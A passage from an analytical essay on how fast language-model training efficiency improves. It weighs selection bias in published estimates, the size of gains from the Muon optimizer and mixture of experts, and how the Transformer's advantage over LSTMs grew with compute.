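A statistician sees the compute, score and year, but not the efficiency. In both years, lab B used four times as much compute as lab A and scored one point higher, so each additional point appears to require 4× as much compute. Each lab doubled its compute between the years, which should add half a point at that rate, but each gained two points. The statistician attributes the other 1.5 points to progress and estimates an efficiency gain of 4^1.5, or 8×, a year, when the true figure is 2×.

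The calculation instead underestimates the yearly gain if the lab with the better methods also trains the larger models. If lab B were the more efficient one by the same margin, it would give only about 1.3× a year.

Whitfill thinks method quality and dataset size could be correlated either positively or negatively. A company with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make progress look slower than it is. But a company with better methods may not need a huge run to beat its rivals, which would make progress look faster than it is. Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true growth in data efficiency set to 45% a year. The estimated growth was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the laboratories differ from each other, which Whitfill had to assume.

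Whitfill estimated the actual bias by comparing exponents. The data exponent β was about 0.37 in experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the methods fixed, but 0.040 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress by dividing β_year by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the yearly log gain nine times too large. Correcting this would shrink a gain of 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

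A factor of nine is probably much too high, because the exponents describe different quantities. The experimental exponent applies only to the reducible loss, while the exponent from Ho and colleagues applies to the whole loss, because their formula has no irreducible part. If the whole loss fell with an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much data would cut it by 57%, far more than anyone observes. Ho and colleagues report that adding an irreducible part barely changed their exponents, but they say their data can't determine that part well.

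The scaling curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured in controlled runs is a fairer comparison. By their formula, the total loss falls by about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, while Ho and colleagues' fit implies about 11%. This check is rough, since the controlled runs used less than 10^18 FLOP and the curve describes only modern Transformers. But the slopes are similar, and the small difference suggests that Ho and colleagues slightly overestimated the contribution of compute and underestimated that of progress.

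### Whether the agreement between methods settles it

In the Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating but still thinks that training efficiency improves several-fold each year. His main reason is that different methods all point to fast progress, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In one case study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU score among older GPT models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

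The agreement would be more convincing if the estimates were more independent. Epoch AI produced most of them, and MIRI took its compute figures from Epoch AI. If those figures are wrong by the same factor for every model, the trend stays the same, but if they have become less accurate over time, the error will affect all the newer estimates. Whitfill also points out that selection bias affects almost every estimate that relies on existing models.

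The fixed-level method helps here because it never has to estimate the effect of extra compute, the step that goes wrong in the example with the two labs. But its estimates can include differences between labs as well as progress over time. In that example, lab B is the first to reach a score of 2, with 4 units of compute. A year later, lab A could reach it with 1 unit. The apparent gain is 4×, but a factor of 2 comes from the gap between the labs.

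In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that many people consider wasteful with compute. The MIRI author repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× a year, and the weighted average fell from almost 60× to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim and called 16× to 26× reasonable, if slightly high, for the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a benchmark score. Both agreed that the figure may be too high for other reasons, such as developers tuning their models to the benchmarks and test questions leaking into training data.

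Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7× a year is the hardest to attribute to selection bias, because it comes closest to a controlled test: they trained the networks themselves on the same data. It is also the lowest estimate, and it excludes gains from better data. All the methods show fast progress, but their estimates differ by about a factor of ten. For language models, a gain of at least 2× a year is likely but not certain. Ho and colleagues' 2.7× would fall to 2× if selection bias had inflated the yearly log gain by a factor of only 1.4, and the 6× from the benchmark scale would fall to 2× if that factor were 2.6. The rough comparison with Gundlach and colleagues' curve shows no sign of such inflation, but it covers only the 2.7× estimate. Rates of 10× or more depend mostly on models from after 2023, and on counting the gains from post-training and distillation without counting all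 the compute they used.

### Training efficiency and the price of using a model

All these estimates cover only the compute needed to train a model once. Using the trained model, called inference, takes additional compute for every question it answers. A method can reduce the compute needed for training or inference without reducing it for the other.

Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency gains in both training and inference for image recognition. By 2017, a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, so the number needed had halved every 15 months. The number needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy fell 10-fold in three and a half years, halving every 13 months. These inference rates are close to the rate for training but are based on far fewer data points.

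The price of training a model can fall much faster than the number of operations it takes. In a public contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost dropped from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations required for that accuracy had fallen by a factor of only 10 over four years. The rest of the drop in cost came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and programs that kept the chips busier. The price of using a model depends on all of these and on the seller's profit margin, so a falling price per answer is poor evidence that training methods have improved.

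Reasoning models have widened the gap between gains in training efficiency and savings for users. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so their higher scores come partly from using more compute on each question. If such a model matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute but writes twenty times as much text per answer, an estimate based on the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance level shows a 10× gain, but heavy users may still pay more.

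## The case that a few breakthroughs carry most of the gain

The yearly estimates measure how fast the required compute falls, but not which ideas reduce it. One explanation is that a few large successes account for most of the gain, and that laboratories have to test many ideas that fail because nobody can reliably tell beforehand which will succeed. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas in small runs, each using 0.1% of the compute planned for its next large model. Together the tests use 10% of that compute. If 99 ideas fail and one halves the compute the large model needs, the laboratory uses only 60% of the planned compute, including the tests.

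### How often large gains would have to occur

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls an improvement of this kind a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The term means nearly the same as compute-equivalent gain, except that Amodei also counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many of these multipliers, frequently about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and very occasionally about 10×.

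He doesn't say how many of each a company finds, so the frequencies in this table are hypothetical. The table also assumes that all the gains combine perfectly.

| Size of multiplier | Log gain of each | Number in ten years | Total log gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.18 | 20 | 3.65 | 39% |
| 2× | 0.69 | 5 | 3.47 | 37% |
| 10× | 2.30 | 1 | 2.30 | 24% |

The total is about 2.6× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. One 10× idea contributes as much as 12 or 13 of the small ones, but the 10× class has the smallest share because it contains only one idea. If the field found three such ideas in ten years instead of one, they would contribute 49% of the total, and the yearly gain would rise to about 4.1×. That is roughly Amodei's guess for the current rate, which other writers dispute.

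Whether a few breakthroughs carry most of the gain therefore depends on how large an improvement must be to count as a breakthrough. If 2× is enough, 6 of the 26 winners in the table account for 61% of the gain. If only 10× counts, the field would need one about every three years to get half its progress from breakthroughs.

Most of Amodei's small multipliers would be too small for Zhao and colleagues' re-test to distinguish from noise. The re-test's short list of winners therefore fits his description, but it can't rule out many small gains.

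### What separates GPT-2 from recent open models

Another way to look for breakthroughs is to compare an old model with current ones. The strong open models of 2025 and 2026 still have the same basic design as GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, with a short list of changes. Few models have all of these changes.

| Part of the recipe | GPT-2 | Recent open models |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | adds a learned vector for each position | rotary positions: rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position |
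| Activation function | ungated | gated |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation | RMS normalisation |
| Attention memory | every attention head stores its own data about earlier tokens | groups of heads share this data, or the model compresses it |
| Feed-forward layers | every token uses the whole layer | mixture of experts |
| Data per parameter | no settled rule | about 20 tokens or more |
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW (a refinement of Adam) or Muon |

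In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each token passes through 8 of a layer's 128 experts.

Nobody knows how many changes researchers have proposed since 2019, but even a partial count is much larger than the number in this table. Narang and colleagues tested more than 40, and Zhao and colleagues tested 19. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers whose inventors claimed speedups of 1.4× to 3×. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) names ten variants of Muon alone. These four papers cover about 80 proposals, with a little overlap, compared with seven lasting changes.

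The seven also differ a lot in size. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives rough estimates, though its writer claims no experience of training language models. It estimates a gain of 2× to 3× from mixture of experts. Five others (gated activations, RMS normalisation, rotary positions, a smoother learning-rate schedule and better tokenizers) give less than 1.5× together, based on measurements by Gundlach and colleagues. The post allows another 2× for tricks those measurements left out. With 3× for mixture of experts and 1.5× for the five, the total is 9×, and mixture of experts supplies half of that gain on a log scale.

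But even the size of the gain from mixture of experts is uncertain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 7×, because a Google model with experts trained seven times faster than a dense model that used the same number of operations per token. The paper also cites a later DeepSeek model that matched a dense Llama 2 model with 40% of the compute, which implies a gain of only 2.5×. On Amodei's scale, 7× would be nearly a breakthrough and 2.5× would be a medium gain.

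Their other estimates need similar caution. They credit sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, with at least a 4.8× gain, which they get by multiplying a 2× reduction in parameters by a 2.4× reduction in time per training step. A model with half the parameters already takes less time per step, so the calculation probably counts part of the gain twice.

### How Muon works and where it came from

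Muon is the newest change on the list, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than most. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 during a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Before Muon, nearly everyone trained language models with AdamW. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (how steeply the loss rises as the parameter increases) and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the parameter, so every parameter gets its own step size. AdamW doesn't take into account that a layer's parameters form a matrix and act together.

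Muon keeps a running average of the gradients and treats it as a matrix M, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the update pushes along each one. In practice a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so the model also learns along directions that were weak in M.

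Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales M to a standard size and repeats this step five times:

> X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each step of Muon's iteration changes a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five steps, singular values of 0.8 and 0.1 become about 1.12 and 0.71, so an eightfold difference shrinks to less than twofold, which is accurate enough for training. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the input and output layers and the smaller parameters.

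The first evidence came from small models. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made the speedrun 1.35× faster. Jordan's group then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters until it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark. This took 10 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 13.3 hours using AdamW. Jordan claims on the project's code page, *Muon optimizer*, that a model trained with Muon learns over 30% more from each token, while training time rises by less than 3%.

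### From the speedrun to very large models

At that point Jordan didn't know whether Muon would work for models above 20 billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI supplied most of the answer in 2025. One of its changes concerned the size of the updates. If a matrix has A rows and B columns, the typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/√max(A, B), so the updates shrink as models grow. Moonshot multiplied them by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which keeps the typical entry at 0.2, about the size of an AdamW update. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the most widely used software library for neural networks, this lets Muon reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.)

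According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. The company used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters, then a variant to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion.

This success depended partly on favourable circumstances. Large models are spread over thousands of chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix, whereas AdamW can treat each parameter separately. In theory, Muon adds only about 0.5% more arithmetic to a run like that of Meta's Llama 3 405B. But a calculation in *Dion* (2025) implies that Muon's arithmetic would take about 24 seconds per step in such a run, because the available software made many chips repeat the same work. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot avoided this problem because its software happened to store the data in a layout that suited Muon, its mixture-of-experts design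 kept most matrices small, and its way of dividing the model spread the work evenly. With a dense model and different software, Moonshot might have concluded that Muon was impractical.

Other developers also adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with it. PyTorch now includes Muon, with Moonshot's scaling as an option.

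### How much of Muon's gain survives careful tests

Wen and colleagues suspected that many claimed gains from new optimizers came from badly tuned baselines. They showed that AdamW could train a 100-million-parameter model up to 2× faster when they changed only the learning rate in a popular recipe borrowed from OpenAI's GPT-3.

They then compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating until nothing improved. Muon and similar optimizers, which also treat each layer as a matrix, were 1.3× to 1.4× faster than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× faster at 1.2 billion. The optimizers that treat parameters separately were all close to AdamW.

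The 1.1× figure may understate Muon's gain for the largest models. It comes from runs with eight times the usual amount of text per parameter, where Muon does relatively worse. Wen and colleagues also had to extrapolate the settings for their biggest models instead of tuning them fully. Finally, Muon does better with large batches, and theirs were far smaller than those used at leading laboratories.

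Large batches let a developer use more chips at once, but beyond a certain size AdamW learns less from each token. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested batches of 25 million tokens and more. Muon kept working at two and three times the standard batch size, on models with up to 72 billion parameters and about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Part of Muon's value is therefore shorter training time, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

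On the 72B model, Muon raised the average coding benchmark score from 59.0 with AdamW to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8. The Muon run also used twice the batch size and a different schedule for increasing it, so the optimizer alone may not explain either change.

| Source | Setting | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and collaborators | speedrun, small model | 1.35× in time |
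| Moonshot AI | usual amount of text per parameter | about 2× in compute |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) | same loss, various batch sizes | 1.11× to 1.18× in tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion parameters | 1.3× to 1.4× in tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, eight times the usual text | 1.1× in tokens |

Muon is almost certainly a real improvement. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained very small language and vision models with the optimizers Muon and AdamW, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But AdamW was ahead on the language models at equal training time, because Muon's update took more than half of each run. They warn that this slowdown may not apply to larger models or faster code.

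The measured gains range from 1.1× to 2×, which matters for the breakthrough argument because a 2× gain contributes about seven times as much log gain as a 1.1× gain. If the careful re-tests are roughly right, the most celebrated recent winner is one of the small multipliers that Amodei describes as frequent, or perhaps a little larger.

Improvements to Muon can shrink even more when the baseline is tuned too. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-tested a variant with a different weight decay rule. The variant beat standard Muon by 1.52× with shared settings, but by only 1.03× after Xin tuned both. The remaining gain was real, since the variant won with all four seeds at the smallest model size. The gain also grew with model size, though the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

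### Objections to reasoning from winners

Adoption is weak evidence of a gain, because developers copy each other and have other reasons to switch. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports choosing Muon for a set of Portuguese language models after a pilot run on about 25 billion tokens. The size of the gradient fluctuated less with Muon (0.077 against 0.191 on one measure). Steadier training is useful, but it doesn't show that Muon needs less compute. Muon also stores half as much data as AdamW, so a team short of memory could choose it for that reason alone.

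A count of widely used methods would also leave out SOAP, an optimizer that did about as well as Muon in the tests of Wen and colleagues. An improved version did slightly better than Muon in the tests of Khona and colleagues. SOAP needs much more memory than Muon, and it was unstable in large runs until Khona and colleagues modified it.

A more serious difficulty is that the biggest breakthrough, the Transformer, dates from 2017. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 20× to 50×, but it can't explain fast progress in later years unless its advantage keeps growing with compute. They also cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer brought nearly 20% of the improvement in language modelling since 2015, a period that includes its invention. The 2026 blog post estimates that all further improvements to the learning method since 2018 amount to less than 10×, or about 30%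 a year, which is far below the measured rates.

Defenders of the breakthrough view can reply that leading companies publish little about their methods, so outsiders may not know the largest recent multipliers. They can also point to a recent candidate, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. But he treats it as a new kind of training, separate from the multipliers, and a gain from spending more isn't a gain in efficiency.

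Finally, successful ideas are much easier to identify in hindsight. Of the ten optimizers in Wen and colleagues' list, eight had a claimed speedup of 2×, including Muon. SOAP had the smallest claimed speedup, 1.4×, and its claim was among the few that nearly held up. Someone choosing by the published numbers would have started with Dion, at 3×.

Earlier results would have been no better a guide. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed an optimizer very similar to Muon. Like Muon, it gave every direction of the update equal strength, but it averaged the updates after this step instead of before and used a slower, exact calculation. A well-tuned standard optimizer beat it in their own best set-up.

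## The case that gains grow with the compute spent

An idea can also fail its first test because the test is too small. Researchers usually try new methods in small training runs, and some methods beat the old one only in large ones. A laboratory that adopts such a method and keeps increasing its training compute gets a growing gain from a single idea, and estimates of yearly progress include that growth as new progress.

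### Why a gain can depend on scale

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A × C^(−α) and the new method's is B × C^(−β), with the same irreducible loss for both. By the definition of the compute-equivalent gain f(C), the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C:

> A × C^(−α) = B × (C/f(C))^(−β)

Solving for the gain gives

> f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks until the old method has the lower loss.

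A hypothetical method might have a gain of 0.8× at 10^17 FLOP, making it worse than the old method there, but its gain could grow as C^0.1, where C is the compute spent. That growth requires only a slightly steeper curve, such as one with an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.084.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Gain of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.8× |
| 10^18 | 1.0× |
| 10^19 | 1.3× |
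| 10^20 | 1.6× |
| 10^21 | 2.0× |
| 10^23 | 3.2× |

At 10^17 FLOP the new method's loss would be about 0.05 higher than the baseline's. That is about ten times the variation Narang and colleagues measured between seeds, so rejecting the method would look safe, and repeating the test with more seeds would only confirm the result. But a developer planning a 10^23 FLOP run would have rejected a method that cuts the compute by more than two-thirds. Zhao and colleagues worked at about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, where this method's gain is 1.7×, so they would probably have noticed it. At 10^19 FLOP the gain would be about the size of their noise floor.

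### What single changes are worth at a small scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains of this kind in the history of language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations at one small scale, training a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They reverted one component of a modern recipe at a time and tried several learning rates for each version. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

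| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| normalisation before each step | normalisation after each step | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | plain gradient descent with one step size for all parameters | 1.67× |
| rotary positions | fixed sine and cosine signals added to each token | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU, an ungated activation | 1.17× |
| RMS normalisation | layer normalisation | 1.09× |
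| smoother learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Every gain is below 2×, and the estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Other researchers have estimated gains from 1.1× to 1.7× for rotary positions, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that gain to depend on the length of the text.

Combining the changes gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains. Reverting the activation, normalisation, position signals and schedule together produced an early Transformer. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55× more efficient than this early one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The modern Transformer's gain over the older kind of network that Transformers replaced was 7.9×, short of the predicted 21.7×.

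They explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine would run worse than the Model T did, because its other parts don't suit that engine. Similarly, removing one component from a modern recipe can hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. An ablation of a finished system may therefore overstate what each part contributed historically.

But the size of the shortfall depends on how they estimated the gain. It was 1.33× from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but 2.7× from individual training runs. On a log scale, 1.33× is less than a quarter of the predicted gain and 2.7× is more than three-quarters, so the evidence for a large interaction among these four changes is weak. The two estimates are closer for the comparison with the older network, at 5.9× from individual runs and 7.9× from the fitted curves.

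### How the Transformer's lead grew

That older network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early Transformers and modern Transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. They trained every model on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and searched for good learning rates separately for each architecture. They fitted a scaling law to each architecture, with an irreducible loss of 1.9.

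| Network | A | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss of about 4.3. The two comparisons used the same algorithms and differed only in the target loss.

The table also shows why a very small test could favour the LSTM. The LSTM's constant A is less than half the Transformer's, so its loss is lower until the two fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP. That is far less compute than it takes to train any practical language model.

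The formula for f(C) implies that the gain grows as C^0.28, or by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, because the LSTM's compute has to grow more than tenfold to match it. The fits don't show why the Transformer's curve is steeper. One likely reason is that an LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at any of them.

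### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other change that helps more at scale is in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at nearly the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

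Gundlach and colleagues did not run an experiment on this change. They calculated its value from the formula that the DeepMind researchers had fitted, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

> loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two recommendations lead to very different models.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
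| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

The Kaplan model is trained on far too little text for its size. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach the same loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The same formula gives a gain that grows with the compute budget, from about 1.0× at 10^19 FLOP to 1.2× at 10^20, 7× at 10^23 and 18× at 10^24.

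This pattern may explain why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it took an expensive search with many large runs. A test at 10^19 FLOP would have correctly found no difference between the rules at that scale.

### The extrapolated total

To estimate the total gain since 2012, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

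| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| changes they treat as scale-invariant | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total means an LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. The two scale-dependent steps account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many smaller improvements could explain the difference.

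Most of the 3,360× gain would not exist at small budgets. At a loss of 5.3, the measured gain over the LSTM is only 7.9×. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers gives only about 76×. If this is right, someone who had trained small models throughout the period would have seen much slower progress than the large laboratories did.

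The explanation depends on fewer changes than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues trained both their LSTMs and their Transformers with the same generous amount of text per parameter, so the Kaplan mistake affected neither. They got 352× by reducing the early Transformer's lead to what it would have been under the Kaplan rule, and the Chinchilla step then reverses that reduction. Multiplied together, the two steps give about 1,300×, roughly what the fitted curves give for a well-balanced early Transformer against the LSTM. If nobody had made the mistake, the total would be the same, and the switch to the Transformer would account for the whole 88%.

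If so, the breakthrough and scale explanations describe the same event. The Transformer was a rare breakthrough, and growing budgets made it worth more each year. This answers the objection that an invention from 2017 can't explain fast progress in the 2020s. But it explains only progress measured against an LSTM. In the same analysis, the gain over a 2018 Transformer that already used the right balance of training text and parameters is 2.6×.

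### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest runs used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves by more than four orders of magnitude. Extending them that far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent without holding that loss fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this range is less informative because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured losses.

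A quarter of the gap is only 0.0065, so an LSTM exponent of about 0.074 instead of 0.067 would be enough to cut the total to 485×. The share of the log gain from the two scale-dependent changes is steadier and stays above half in all of these variations.

Statistical error in the fits is small, at most 0.001 for each exponent. The bigger risk is that the LSTM was badly tuned, especially at the larger sizes, which would flatten its curve. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might narrow the gap. They mention that plain gradient descent looked hopeless for Transformers until someone found settings that nearly closed its gap with the usual optimizer.

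As precautions, they started from a strong LSTM recipe published in 2017, turned off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) because it hurt the result, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one at every scale. The exponent for their modern Transformer is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group measured, which supports the Transformer side of the comparison. The LSTM side has no similar check.

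Two details of the set-up could also distort the LSTM's exponent.

 

The learning rate search covered networks up to 256 units wide, but the largest LSTMs were 384 units wide, so their learning rates came from an extrapolated trend. If those rates were poor, the LSTM would look worse at the sizes that determine the slope.

The largest LSTM also has most of its parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, this table holds about 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters, and the part that does the recurrent calculation holds only about 1.2 million. In the largest Transformer, the layers hold more than half of the parameters. As an LSTM gets wider, its recurrent part grows with the square of the width and the table grows only in proportion to the width, so the recurrent part would make up a much larger share of a very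 large LSTM. The loss of such a model might not follow the slope of the small ones, and could be higher or lower than that slope predicts.

Translation provides an outside check. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain from results in the paper that introduced it. One Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23×. A larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52×. At those two budgets, the fitted curves for the early Transformer and the LSTM imply gains of roughly 90× and 175×. So the gain in translation grew with compute, as the scale explanation predicts, but it was three to four times smaller than the curves imply. The comparison is loose, because both rival systems combined several models, neither was an LSTM, and translation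 is a different task from predicting web text.

The experiments also left a lot out. All the networks trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably understates the Transformer's advantage, since attention is good at using text from far back. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the analysis omits methods for handling long texts, which should account for some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of mixture of experts, tokenizers or data, and their study stops in 2023. They also note that compute is a narrow measure, since RMS normalisation and better schedules save little compute but make training more reliable.

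### Ideas that need compute and ideas that don't

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones. The compute-dependent group helps little or does harm at small scale but brings large benefits at large scale. They class rotary positions, layer normalisation and FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same attention calculation on a graphics chip) as compute-independent. They class the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention (in which all of a layer's attention heads share one set of stored data about earlier tokens) as compute-dependent.

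To test the division, they trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps each variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached it, they instead compared how long the variant and the baseline took to reach the variant's best loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
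|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary positions | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary positions and FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention improved with model size, as the researchers expected, though neither beat the baseline. More surprisingly, the three changes thought to be compute-independent gave a smaller combined gain in the larger model (1.8×) than in the smaller one (3.5×). If that trend continued, a small test would overstate their benefit at larger scale, whereas the hypothetical method shows how a small test can understate a gain.

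But their table contradicts itself. At 110 million parameters, the lowest loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 for the baseline. A model that ends well below the baseline's loss must have reached that loss earlier in training, so its gain should be above 1×, but the table lists 0.96×. Either the losses or the gains are wrong. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly worse to clearly better between the two sizes, which would be stronger evidence for their argument than the result they report. The experiment can't settle much either way, because the two sizes differ by only about a factor of two and training stopped at about a twelfth of the usual length.

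Their explanation for the division is also doubtful. They observe that the compute-dependent changes all affect attention, but warn that this could be a coincidence. Mixture of experts doesn't really fit this pattern because, as they say, the experts usually replace the feed-forward layers.

Mixture of experts is probably the best candidate for a second architecture whose gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2×. Forethought argues that this is too low and cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with compute, but the larger gain came at the smaller scale, so at least one figure must depend on its study's set-up. A reader commenting on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* describes a 2025 paper in which a model that uses one in eight of its experts gains 3× over a dense model,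 and one that uses one in 32 gains 6×. By the reader's account, these models need three and six times as many tokens per active parameter to reach those gains. A comparison that gives both kinds of model the same amount of text per parameter therefore gives the mixture of experts too little and measures a smaller gain.

Later stages of training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never answers correctly rarely gets a reward to learn from. Forethought cites several works in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. It expects such gains to grow with compute but calls the evidence inconclusive, since nobody has measured a curve like the one for the LSTM and the Transformer.

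### Whether larger runs would rescue the failures

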